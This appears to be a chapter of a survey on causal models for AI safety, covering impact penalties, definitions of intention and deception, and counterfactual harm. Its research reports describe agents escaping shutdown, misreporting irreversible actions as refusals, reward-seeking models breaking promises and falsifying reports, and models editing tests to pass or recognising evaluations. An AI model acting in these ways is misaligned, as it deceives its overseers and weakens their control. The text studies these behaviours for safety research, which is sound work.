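The off-switch world shows why rollouts matter. The agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step that the agent stays on, with future rewards discounted by a factor of 0.996 per step. Disabling the switch at once is then worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the calculation assumes that an agent pursuing this goal would disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling it is therefore only 1. With rollouts,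 the penalty is much larger because staying on is compared with shutting down.

A penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage an agent from escaping shutdown, because an agent that escapes can do more than one that is off. Penalising gains as well can discourage escape, but Krakovna and colleagues warn that it can also discourage agents from making desirable changes.

These agents relied on a perfect simulator to find out what would have happened if they had done nothing. Outside a simulator, the two penalties require different kinds of knowledge. Turner and colleagues' penalty compares the average results of two actions taken from the same state, which an experiment can estimate. The other penalty requires a counterfactual about the particular case, namely what state would have followed if the agent had never acted.

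The simpler comparison can miss harms that are offset by equal benefits, though. In the flip model from the first section, a treatment kills some patients and saves equally many others. An auxiliary goal of keeping patients alive has the same expected value whether or not the agent treats them, so the agent receives no penalty for the deaths.

Doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. If the crash is the baseline, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. They suggest "follow the road" as a better baseline, but say that such defaults are hard to define for tasks in general. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes another option, Kosoy's 2021 proposal to compare the agent's expected performance with that of an agent that always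 hands decisions to a human. Penalties for harm also need a default, such as the reference action in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### Side effects in language-model agents

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language models. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several weaker overseers, which can be smaller models. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious baseline action, such as deferring to a person. The weight on the penalty rises after each bad outcome and falls after good ones, so that the rate of bad outcomes settles near a preset target.

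In Overman and Bayati's tests, this method constrained a stronger model that was deliberately misaligned on coding tasks, and it reduced ethical violations in text-based games. The actual violation rates were close to the targets. But the guarantee relies on the agent falling back on the baseline action when the weight is high enough, so that action must be safe. On the winding road, doing nothing would not be a safe baseline.

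Another objection, raised in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), is that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's future options rather than those of the people it affects. The two often overlap, since a broken vase is of no use to anyone. But an action could take away someone else's options while leaving the agent's intact.

Much of the recent work on side effects tests language-model agents directly, without calculating a baseline. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents hold back when they should, and reports that some take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that damage correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. One experiment blocked deletions and other destructive actions until the agent cited new evidence from its workspace or the user confirmed the request a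 second time. This reduced these unnecessary corrections by about 72%.

A block of this kind is less ambitious than an impact penalty, but it doesn't require anyone to work out what would have happened otherwise. However, it relies on a list of irreversible actions, which can be incomplete. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) gives agents tasks in which merely reading some information can permanently rule out a change they need to make.

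## Intention and the agent's own model of the world

A recommender can have an instrumental control incentive on its users' opinions even if its best policy doesn't change those opinions. Intention is narrower because it concerns why a particular agent acted as it did. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that deception, manipulation and legal responsibility all depend on intention, but that researchers often avoid attributing it to AI systems because there is no agreed definition that applies to them.

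### Acting for the sake of an outcome

Ward and colleagues build on a definition from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Roughly, an agent acts in order to affect an outcome if it would have no reason to act if the outcome were certain anyway. In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is about to have lunch with Sibella, because Rufus stands between him and an inheritance. Louis wouldn't plant the bomb if Rufus were certain to die anyway, but he would still plant it if Sibella were. He therefore intends to affect whether Rufus dies, and Sibella's death is a side effect.

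This simple version fails if Louis wants both of them dead. If either death were certain, he would still plant the bomb to cause the other, so he would seem to intend neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for a smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would remove the reason to act. Here, that set contains both deaths.

Under this definition, the outcomes an agent intends to affect also depend on which alternatives his action is compared with. Suppose a philanthropist gains 1 for each school or clinic he supports and loses 1 in overhead if he runs any programme. One programme supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, worth 8 after overhead, and another supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, worth 6. He picks the first. If 5 schools were certain to be supported anyway, the other programme would be worth 9, so compared with that programme he intends to affect only the schools. Compared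 with doing nothing, he intends to affect both, because doing nothing would be as good only if both the 5 schools and the 4 clinics were certain to be supported anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the set of alternatives to the modeller, but suggest including a default action and sometimes the action society regards as moral.

So far, the definition identifies the variables an agent intends to affect, but not which values it wants them to take. A surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient to die. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that the agent intends to bring about the best value it considers possible.

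Whether an agent intends an outcome also depends on the choice of variables. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends it to hit him but doesn't intend to kill him. If the model has a single variable for both, the same person intends the man's death.

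### The viewer who falls asleep

Ward and colleagues object that choosing the best possible value can give the wrong answer. They describe a video recommender whose users sometimes fall asleep with the app running. To put numbers on this, suppose the recommender can show an addictive video, which everyone awake watches for an hour, or a dull one, which nobody chooses to watch. One user in ten falls asleep whichever video is on, and the app then runs for eight hours. The recommender maximises viewing time, so it shows the addictive video.

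| User | Hours with addictive video | Hours with dull video | Does the recommender intend the result? (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner) | Does it intend the result? (Ward and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Awake | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Asleep | 8 | 8 | Yes | No |

The best possible viewing time is eight hours. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the recommender therefore intends only the eight hours, which it cannot influence, and not the one hour that explains its choice. Ward and colleagues fix this by defining which outcomes an agent intends in particular cases, each case being one complete setting of the noise. Their test has four steps.

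1. Run the causal model with the agent's actual policy π. Choose some variables Y and some cases w, and record the values that Y takes in those cases.
2. Run the model again with an alternative policy π′ and the same noise, but supply the recorded values of Y in the cases w.
3. Check whether the alternative is now at least as good, that is, whether E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y as recorded in the cases w].
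4. Check that no smaller selection of variables and cases would have been enough. If so, the agent intended the recorded outcomes.

In the example, showing addictive videos gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7 hours on average, and showing dull ones gives 0.8. Supplying the recorded hour for every user who is awake raises the average for dull videos to 1.7. Supplying the recorded values for sleeping users adds nothing, so step 4 leaves them out. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intends an outcome in this sense, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. An agent therefore can't intend something it believes it can't affect.

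### How intentions differ from incentives

Ward and colleagues prove that intention and instrumental control incentives have the same graphical test. But in a particular model, an agent can have the incentive without the intention.

For example, the earlier recommender that showed calm posts but still had an incentive on opinion doesn't intend to keep opinions unchanged. If opinions were certain to stay unchanged, it would still show calm posts, because they would get 0.4 clicks and heated posts would get 0.3.

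The version in which heated posts earn 0.7 clicks is more troubling. Calm posts would earn 0.5 clicks from users whose opinions had already changed, so they would still earn 0.2 fewer than heated posts if that change were guaranteed. By this test, the recommender doesn't intend to change opinions, yet it would switch to calm posts if heated ones stopped changing them. Adding clicks to the set of outcomes doesn't help, because guaranteeing the clicks alone would be enough to satisfy the test.

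The test finds only outcomes that are sufficient reasons for a choice, and here the change in opinion is necessary but not sufficient. A rule against intentional manipulation would therefore miss a recommender that shows heated posts only because they change people's minds. The result also depends on the 0.5 clicks for a calm post shown to a user with a changed opinion, a number that isn't in the recommender's logs.

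### Deception

In 2023, Ward and others defined deception in terms of intention and belief. Sahbane and colleagues summarise the definition as follows. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would have acted differently on observing that it was false. One agent deceives another about a statement if:

- it intentionally causes the other agent's decision,
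- the other agent believes the statement, which is false, and
- it doesn't believe the statement itself.

In the bluffing game described earlier, a weak player who defends meets all three conditions. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the player would rather retreat, so it defends to prevent an attack. The opponent holds back, as it would if it had seen that the player was strong. The player doesn't count as believing that it is strong, because it defends whether it observes that it is strong or weak.

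The definition excludes honest mistakes, since someone who passes on a falsehood they believe fails the last condition. It also excludes lies that could not affect what the listener does, because the listener then has no belief in the required sense. The definition is therefore narrower than the everyday meaning of deception, but it lets a program check for deception without access to anyone's thoughts. Sahbane and colleagues' program checks every possible case, which works only in small games.

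### Whose causal model counts

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man who sets out to kill his uncle. On the way, he becomes so agitated that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. In a model of the facts, the pedestrian's death is the death the man wanted, but in his own model the pedestrian is a stranger, and he didn't mean to hit anyone. Ward and colleagues conclude that an agent's intentions depend on its own model of the world.

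An AI system's model is hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the test. An experimenter makes the outcome certain and watches whether the agent changes its policy, instead of calculating whether an alternative policy would be as good. They prove that this gives the same answers as the original test if the agent responds optimally to every such intervention and departs from the alternative policy only when it gains by doing so.

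They apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put it directly in front of the trained agent, the agent still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Agents trained with coins in many places did change course, which suggests that they intended to get the coin.

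Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for medical help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural test, it had intended to get the user medical help. In another conversation, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said it, but carried on if the user said "apple".

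A third case was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. The added sentence may instead have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the sentence did more than make an outcome certain. Any test that edits the prompt has this problem, because a prompt is also evidence about the situation.

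### What behaviour reveals about an agent's beliefs

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an observer can learn about an agent's causal model without any such experiments. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to its own model, and that the observer has records of the agent's decisions, their results and the utility the agent received. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where it trained.

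Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In training, 40% of patients recover with treatment 0 and 60% with treatment 1. A hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a certain level. They describe two models that match all the training data but favour different treatments for these patients.

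| Situation | Recovery with treatment 0 | Recovery with treatment 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Blood pressure fixed, one model | 20% | 80% |
| Blood pressure fixed, the other model | 80% | 40% |

This follows from the training data, in which 40% of patients had this blood pressure anyway. Of these patients, all who got treatment 1 recovered, and so did half of those who got treatment 0. The AI's model has to match these results. But the data don't show how the other 60% would have done at this blood pressure, so the model could predict that all of them would recover or that none would. Predicted recovery is therefore between 40% and 100% with treatment 1, and between 20% and 80% with treatment 0. The AI could believe that treatment 1 is better by as much as 80 percentage points or worse by as much as 40, so an observer can't rule out either choice.

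If more training patients had this blood pressure, the ranges would be narrower, and one treatment might be better under every model that fits. The observer could then be sure that the AI would avoid the other treatment. Evidence from several environments also narrows the ranges. But if the AI knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, the observer can't rule anything out from its past behaviour.

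The ranges widen if the AI pursues something other than the recorded utility. Suppose it has its own measure of health, and the observer knows only that at least 90% of patients who recover by the recorded measure also recover by the AI's. Treatment 1 could then seem better to the AI by as much as 82 points or worse by as much as 64. If nothing connects the two measures, the observer learns nothing about what the AI will choose.

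Bellot and colleagues also ask what an AI believes about the harm it does. In this example, harm is the probability that a patient fails to recover with treatment 1 but would have recovered with treatment 0. From the recovery rates alone, the AI could believe this probability is anything from 0 to 40%. It is 0 if treatment 1 cures everyone treatment 0 would have cured, and 40% if it cures none of them.

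In general, the lower limit is the default treatment's recovery rate minus the chosen treatment's, or zero if that difference is negative. The upper limit is the smaller of the default's recovery rate and the chosen treatment's failure rate. The formula in Bellot and colleagues' theorem is different and appears to be a mistake, since it can imply that a treatment that cures everyone does harm, but it gives the same range in this example.

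Beliefs about counterfactual fairness are even harder to infer. If utility runs from 0 to 1, the range for how much better or worse a person would have done as a member of another group is always exactly 1 wide and includes zero. An observer can therefore never conclude from behaviour that an AI believes its decisions are unfair in this sense, or that it believes they are close to fair.

### Capable agents and their models of the world

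In 2024, Richens and Everitt proved a result that seems more optimistic. The Causal Incentives Working Group summarises it as showing that an agent needs a causal model to cope robustly with changes in its environment. According to Ward and colleagues, the result also means that an observer could infer the correct causal model from the behaviour of an agent that adapts well to interventions.

The two results are compatible because they assume different evidence. Bellot and colleagues' observer has records from one environment or a few, while Richens and Everitt consider an agent that does well across a wide range of environments. Such an agent must have learned a lot about cause and effect, and its choices across them would show what it had learned.

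Even this evidence may not reveal what the agent believes about harm. One agent might believe the no-effect model of the coin example and another the flip model. If both maximise the survival rate, they will make the same choices under every intervention on treatment and survival, because the two models predict the same survival rates. Their beliefs would affect their choices only if their objectives already distinguished between a treatment that kills some patients while saving others and one that has no effect on anyone.

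### Changing what a language model believes

With language models, the question is often which objective training has produced. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever an automated grader scores highly. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves just like one that pursues the developers' intentions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what a model believes about its grader.

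1. Generate two sets of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader prefers one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. The other set reverses the two preferences.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks, and compare how often they use each style.

If the copies follow the grader's supposed preference, the model is "reward-seeking" on those tasks. The documents describe only what the grader and the leadership want, not how AI models behave, so they give the copies no behaviour to imitate.

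Højmark and colleagues did not simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because the model might not believe it or might recognise a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 did recognise the test and wrote its code in the style that users preferred. The parties' preferences also need to oppose each other. In early experiments that changed only one party's preferences, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style and inferred that the leadership must want it too.

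To test the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version was trained to please, except that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users in three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader.

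They then tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to follow the grader rose during training, while preferences between the other parties changed much less. In another experiment, they replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then needed that tool to complete its work.

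| Checkpoint | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern. In one transcript from the late checkpoint, the model described its plan as "explicit deception" and then carried it out.

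A causal diagram requires the modeller to specify the agent's utility before looking for incentives, so it could not have produced these results. Højmark and colleagues instead infer from the model's behaviour which of several possible objectives it responds to, and how strongly. Their experiment also supports estimates about individual runs. If someone could replay each run of the late checkpoint with the opposite belief and the same randomness, between 78% and 87% of runs would break the promise under the first belief and keep it under the second. For the early checkpoint, the range is 16% to 40%. The effect in the late checkpoint is large enough that the usual uncertainty about counterfactuals makes little difference.

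One weakness of the method is that fine-tuning on thousands of documents may change more than one belief. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model break fewer promises than before, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty. Models also sometimes fail to recall a new belief during a task, so finding no difference doesn't prove that a model ignores its grader. Nor does the method show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run.

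Researchers can also intervene inside a model. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of its grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training.

### Do trained models follow their incentives?

An optimal agent that maximised its grader's score would break the promise whenever it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and never when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The late o3 checkpoint came close to this, unlike the early one. Training that rewards cheating seems to have a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on programming problems, and both learned to pass by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b,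 but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. Training can also produce a goal that nobody rewarded directly, as it did in the CoinRun agent that ran past its coin. The incentives in a diagram therefore seem a better guide to where training pushes a model than to what any particular model will do.

Goals that a model receives in its instructions control its behaviour less strongly. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct goals that it could preserve only by doing something harmful. An agent that maximised the assigned goal would do the harm every time, but Qwen's choices depended on both the importance of the goal and the severity of the harm. The researchers also had it rank goals and harms separately, and the sum of the two scores explained more than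 half of the variation in its choices on held-out combinations.

The form of the test also changed the results. Qwen took harmful actions more often when it had to respond by calling a software tool than when it could reply in ordinary text. It took them less often when it had to discover the conflict for itself, for example by searching a simulated mailbox, but mostly because it never got as far as either doing the harm or refusing. The low rate in these tests is therefore weak evidence of what Qwen would do once it understood the choice.

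## Harm as a comparison with what would have happened

In the experiments on Qwen, researchers decided in advance which actions were harmful. A system that prescribes drugs or manages money will encounter cases that nobody has labelled, so a rule against harm needs a definition that the system can apply to new cases. Richens and colleagues took a definition from philosophy and turned it into a formula.

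### The comparative account

According to the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms someone overall if they would have been better off without it, and benefits them if they would have been worse off. Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, calls this probably the most widely held account, but argues against it. The account is attractive partly because it can explain why death is usually bad for the person who dies, since they would otherwise have had more good years.

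Philosophers often state the account in terms of possible worlds. In Hanna's version (*Harm*, 2015), we compare how well off someone is as a result of an event with how well off they are in the closest possible world where the event doesn't happen. We can compute that other world with a structural causal model.

*A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2022) distinguishes the counterfactual account from two rivals. The temporal account compares a person's condition with their earlier condition, while on non-comparative accounts harm depends only on whether the person is badly off. Suppose a drug slows a disease without stopping it. The patient ends up sicker than before, which counts as harm on the temporal account, and on a non-comparative account if the patient is sick enough. On the counterfactual account the drug helped, because the patient would have been even sicker without it. Conversely,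 Richens and colleagues point out that someone who steals half of a lottery winner's money has harmed the winner, even though the winner is still rich.

The formula below measures only overall harm. In an example of Carlson's, a rescuer breaks your leg while saving your life. The broken leg is a harm in one respect, but the rescue benefits you overall, so the formula would count the rescue as harmless.

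The account has well-known counterexamples, and *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (Klocksiem, 2012) responds to five objections. More recently, *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (Wingårdh, 2026) argues that in most ordinary cases it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off otherwise. A structural causal model rules this out by assumption, because its equations and noise always determine what would have happened.

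### The formulas for harm and benefit

Richens and colleagues consider an agent that takes a single action a in circumstances x, with outcome y. The person affected has a utility function U, and the modeller chooses a baseline action ā. Let U_ā be the utility the same person would have had under the baseline, with the same noise. The harm that the action did is then

h(a, x, y) = E[max(0, U_ā − U) | a, x, y],

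and the benefit is

b(a, x, y) = E[max(0, U − U_ā) | a, x, y].

The harm after the fact is how much better off the person would have been in the counterfactual outcome under the baseline, or zero if they would have been no better off. To predict an action's harm, we average this amount over the possible outcomes. The beliefs about harm in the earlier medical example from Bellot and colleagues were predictions of this kind.

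In any one case, the person is better off than under the baseline, worse off, or the same, so harm and benefit are never both positive. Both can be positive on average, though, because an action may help some people and hurt others.

The two averages obey a simple equation:

E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x] = E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x].

The proof uses the identity max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, which holds for any number z. Benefit minus harm is therefore U − U_ā in each case, and averaging gives the result.

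A randomised trial can measure the right-hand side, but generally not the two terms on the left. In the coin example, expected harm and benefit are both 0 in the no-effect model and both 0.5 in the flip model.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

The main example in Richens and colleagues is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With treatment 1, half of the 40% who are not cured survive anyway, so total survival is 60% + 20% = 80%, the same as with treatment 2.

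To calculate harm, we need to know who would have survived anyway. The model has three noise terms, which are independent of one another:

- Half of patients are robust, meaning they recover without treatment.
- 40% are resistant to treatment 1, which does nothing for them.
- 20% are allergic to treatment 2, which kills them.

A patient on treatment 1 survives if they are robust or not resistant, and a patient on treatment 2 survives if they are not allergic. Multiplying the probabilities gives the share of patients of each kind.

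| Compared with no treatment, the patient | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lives either way | 50% | 40% |
| Lives only if treated | 30% | 40% |
| Dies only if treated | 0% | 10% |
| Dies either way | 20% | 10% |

Utility is 1 for survival and 0 for death, and the baseline is no treatment. Expected benefit is then the share of patients who live only if treated, and expected harm is the share who die only if treated. Treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and an expected harm of 0. Treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. For both treatments, benefit minus harm is 0.3, which matches the rise in survival from 50% to 80%.

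The formula also applies to individual deaths. A patient who dies on treatment 1 would certainly have died without it, so the treatment did no harm. A patient who dies on treatment 2 must have been allergic to it, but had an even chance of surviving untreated, so the harm is 0.5.

Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, but its expected harm is 0.1, because the disease would have killed half of those patients anyway. Some people would say that the treatment also harmed the patients who would have died anyway. Carlson describes similar cases, in which one injury prevents a worse one, as a prominent problem for the comparative account.

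The 0.1 also depends on the assumption that allergy is unrelated to robustness. If every allergic patient would have died of the disease anyway, survival on each treatment would be the same and the harm would be zero.

### Why maximising utility ignores the difference

An agent that maximises the patient's expected utility is indifferent between the two treatments. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1, but they offer no data. By the equation above, the agent ranks actions by expected benefit minus expected harm, plus the utility of the baseline, which is the same for every action. Adding the same amount to an action's expected benefit and expected harm therefore doesn't change its score. For example, a treatment's score stays the same if it saves one more patient in ten and also kills one more in ten.

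Such an agent gives a unit of harm the same weight as a unit of benefit, even when one person is harmed and another benefits. Richens and colleagues call it "harm indifferent", a name that could mislead because the agent does avoid harm that brings no benefit.

Their remedy is to maximise what they call harm-penalised utility,

V = U − λh,

where λ is the agent's harm aversion. Combined with the earlier equation, this means the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

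E[b] − (1 + λ) E[h].

With λ = 0, this is ordinary expected utility. With a positive λ, one more unit of expected harm is acceptable only if it brings at least 1 + λ more units of expected benefit. A negative λ would make the agent seek out harm.

For any positive λ, the agent will never choose an action if another has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm, because the other action would score higher. It therefore prefers treatment 1, which scores 0.8, to treatment 2, which scores 0.8 − 0.1λ.

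Suppose only treatment 2 were available. Leaving patients untreated scores 0.5, so at λ = 3 the agent has no preference between treating and not treating. With λ above 3, it would withhold a treatment that raises survival by 30 percentage points, because the treatment saves only four patients for each one it kills. So even a modest λ can set a demanding standard when the harm is death.

### The investment assistant

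Another example from Richens and colleagues distinguishes harm aversion from the ordinary caution it can resemble, which economists often model as risk aversion. Alice invests $80 in the stock market and expects a normally distributed return with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply her stake by any number K from 0 to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to her return for certain, or cancel the investment and give back her $80.

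The baseline is to leave the investment alone (K = 1). The harm and benefit formulas give the following figures.

| Action | Average return | Standard deviation | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave it alone | $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Multiply by 20 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,058 | $158 |
| Make the trade | $110 | $100 | $10 | $0 |
| Cancel | $80 | $0 | $31 | $51 |

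An assistant that maximises the average return multiplies the stake by 20. If Alice would have lost $100, she then loses $2,000.

A risk-averse assistant maximises the average return minus λ times its variance. If λ = 0.004 and the variance of Alice's investment is 10,000, leaving it alone scores 100 − 40 = 60, and the trade scores 110 − 40 = 70. The best multiple, K = 1.25, scores 62.5. Cancelling scores 80, because a guaranteed $80 has no variance. The assistant therefore cancels, although Alice would have had about a 58% chance of earning more than $80 if it had left her investment alone.

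When λ is below 0.003125, the assistant raises the stake instead of cancelling. The best multiple, K, is 1/(200λ), up to the limit of 20, which gives 1.6 at the threshold. Richens and colleagues write that the assistant may also reduce Alice's investment, but their formulas imply that it either multiplies the stake by at least 1.6 or cancels.

The assistant never makes the trade, even though the trade leaves Alice $10 better off in every case. This result depends somewhat on the size of the gain, since a trade worth $12 would be the best choice for some values of λ, but the reason behind it is general. Variance measures the spread of Alice's returns regardless of its source. The assistant is therefore penalized for market swings that Alice had already accepted, and it can avoid the penalty by overriding her decision.

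A harm-averse assistant does not count those swings against the trade, because they would have happened under the baseline too. The trade therefore does no harm. Cancelling would harm Alice whenever the market did well, by depriving her of the gains she would have made. It also has a lower average return than the trade, so this assistant never cancels.

The assistant isn't especially cautious, though. Each additional multiple of the stake adds $100 to the average return but only $8.33 to expected harm, because Alice is worse off only when the return is negative. The assistant therefore multiplies the stake by 20 when λ is below about 11.9, and switches directly to the trade above that. With λ = 10, it would still give Alice a 16% chance of losing money, and her average loss in those cases would be about $1,050. The penalty is proportional to the loss, so it is no larger for one ruinous loss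 than for many small losses with the same total.

The counterfactual in this example is unusually easy to work out. If Alice's trades are too small to move the market, anyone can look up the actual return and calculate what she would have earned. When a patient dies, there is no comparable record of what would have happened otherwise.

A designer could also reward the trade directly, without calculating harm. But the designer would need to know about the trade in advance, and Richens and colleagues prove that any objective based only on circumstances, actions and outcomes can give a needlessly harmful action the highest score after some change in the environment.

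They also suggest more ambitious uses for the formula. An agent that chooses a series of treatments for depression could be penalized for harm at each step, with standard clinical guidelines as the baseline. The formula can measure the harm of an event as well as an action. For example, one model could generate the brain scan that a patient with multiple sclerosis would have had without the disease, and another could use the difference between that scan and the real one to predict how many years of healthy life are lost. Their only application to real data is simpler and concerns the dose of a drug.

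### Choosing a dose of aripiprazole

Crippa and Orsini (2016), in *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means*, combined five placebo-controlled trials of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, with nearly 1,600 patients in total and fixed doses of up to 30 mg a day. The trials measured changes in a 30-item symptom score, with each item rated from 1 to 7. Improvement over placebo averaged 4.5 points at 5 mg, 8.1 at 10 mg and about 10 at 15 mg. It peaked at 10.4 points at 19.3 mg, then fell slightly at higher doses.

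Richens and colleagues turned the fitted curve into a causal model. A patient on dose a improves by

y = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε,

where f is a fixed function that bends the line as the dose rises. The coefficients θ₁ and θ₂ are normally distributed, with means of 0.937 and −1.156 and variances of 0.03 and 0.10. The noise ε stands for everything else that affects the patient's symptoms. It has the same value whatever the dose, so it cancels when we compare a patient on the drug with the same patient off it.

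Utility is the improvement in symptoms, and the baseline is no drug. A patient suffers harm if the drug's effect on them at dose a, θ₁a + θ₂f(a), is negative. Expected harm therefore depends on the average effect at that dose and its standard deviation. It rises as the effect becomes more variable and falls as the average improves.

The best dose is 19.3 mg a day with λ = 0, which is the peak of the curve, and 17.3 mg with λ = 100. Richens and colleagues chose a large λ because medical treatments need a high ratio of benefit to harm. They also report that lowering the dose below the peak can cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the drug's effect by only 2%. Halving the harm reduces the effect by 0.2%.

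The 90% reduction occurs at a dose below the 17.3 mg optimum. The table shows the formula's result at each dose, in points on the symptom scale.

| Dose a day | Average effect | Standard deviation of effect | Expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19.3 mg | 10.40 | 3.95 | 0.0052 |
| 17.3 mg | 10.31 | 3.40 | 0.0012 |
| 16.3 mg | 10.19 | 3.15 | 0.0005 |

Reducing the dose to 16.3 mg avoids about 0.005 points of expected harm and gives up about 0.2 points of average improvement, roughly 44 times as much. Whether that is worthwhile depends entirely on λ. The reduction looks more favourable in percentages because the initial harm is tiny compared with the initial benefit.

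### The assumptions behind the dose figures

The most important assumption Richens and colleagues make is that the variances describe how much the drug's effect differs between patients. But Crippa and Orsini estimated the variances to describe uncertainty about the average curve, and used them to calculate its confidence intervals. The model therefore measures something closer to the risk that aripiprazole is worse than placebo on average. More trials would reduce the variances, so the calculated harm would fall even if every patient responded as before.

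The drug's effect could vary much more between patients than it does in the model. If the effect at 19.3 mg had a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 3.95, expected harm would be about 0.77 points, roughly 150 times the figure in the table. In the trials, patients' changes in score had standard deviations of 18 to 29 points within each group. Some of that spread may come from differences in patients' response to the drug, but the model includes all of it in ε, where it can't contribute to harm.

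Estimating how much responses differ is difficult. *Understanding variability* describes two analyses by McCutcheon and colleagues of the same 17,202 patients in antipsychotic trials. The first found that responses varied less on the drugs than on placebo. The second found that responses varied more on the drugs, after the researchers dropped an assumption that the effects of drug and placebo were positively correlated.

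Richens and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that θ₁ and θ₂ are independent. Crippa and Orsini report a covariance of −0.05 between them, so errors in the two estimates partly offset each other. Including this covariance reduces the standard deviation at 19.3 mg from 3.95 to about 1.7. Expected harm is then practically zero at every dose, and a harm aversion of 100 does not change the best dose.

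The model omits side effects because utility includes only the symptom score. Adding them to utility would help, but a patient whose improvement in symptoms outweighed the side effects would still count as unharmed, like the person with the broken leg.

Finally, the starting point of 19.3 mg depends on the shape of the fitted curve. In *Antipsychotic dose and efficacy for acute schizophrenia spectrum disorders*, Furukawa, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed 12 aripiprazole trials with 3,228 participants and found that the benefit levels off between 8 and 12 mg a day, with 10.2 mg achieving 95% of the maximum effect. When they changed the points at which their curve could bend, the level part began anywhere from 10 to 20 mg. That is a much larger shift than the 2 mg from setting λ to 100. Since side effects increase with dose, a doctor could use the average curve to justify a lower dose without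 estimating counterfactual harm.

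## Choosing the baseline, the options and the causal paths for harm

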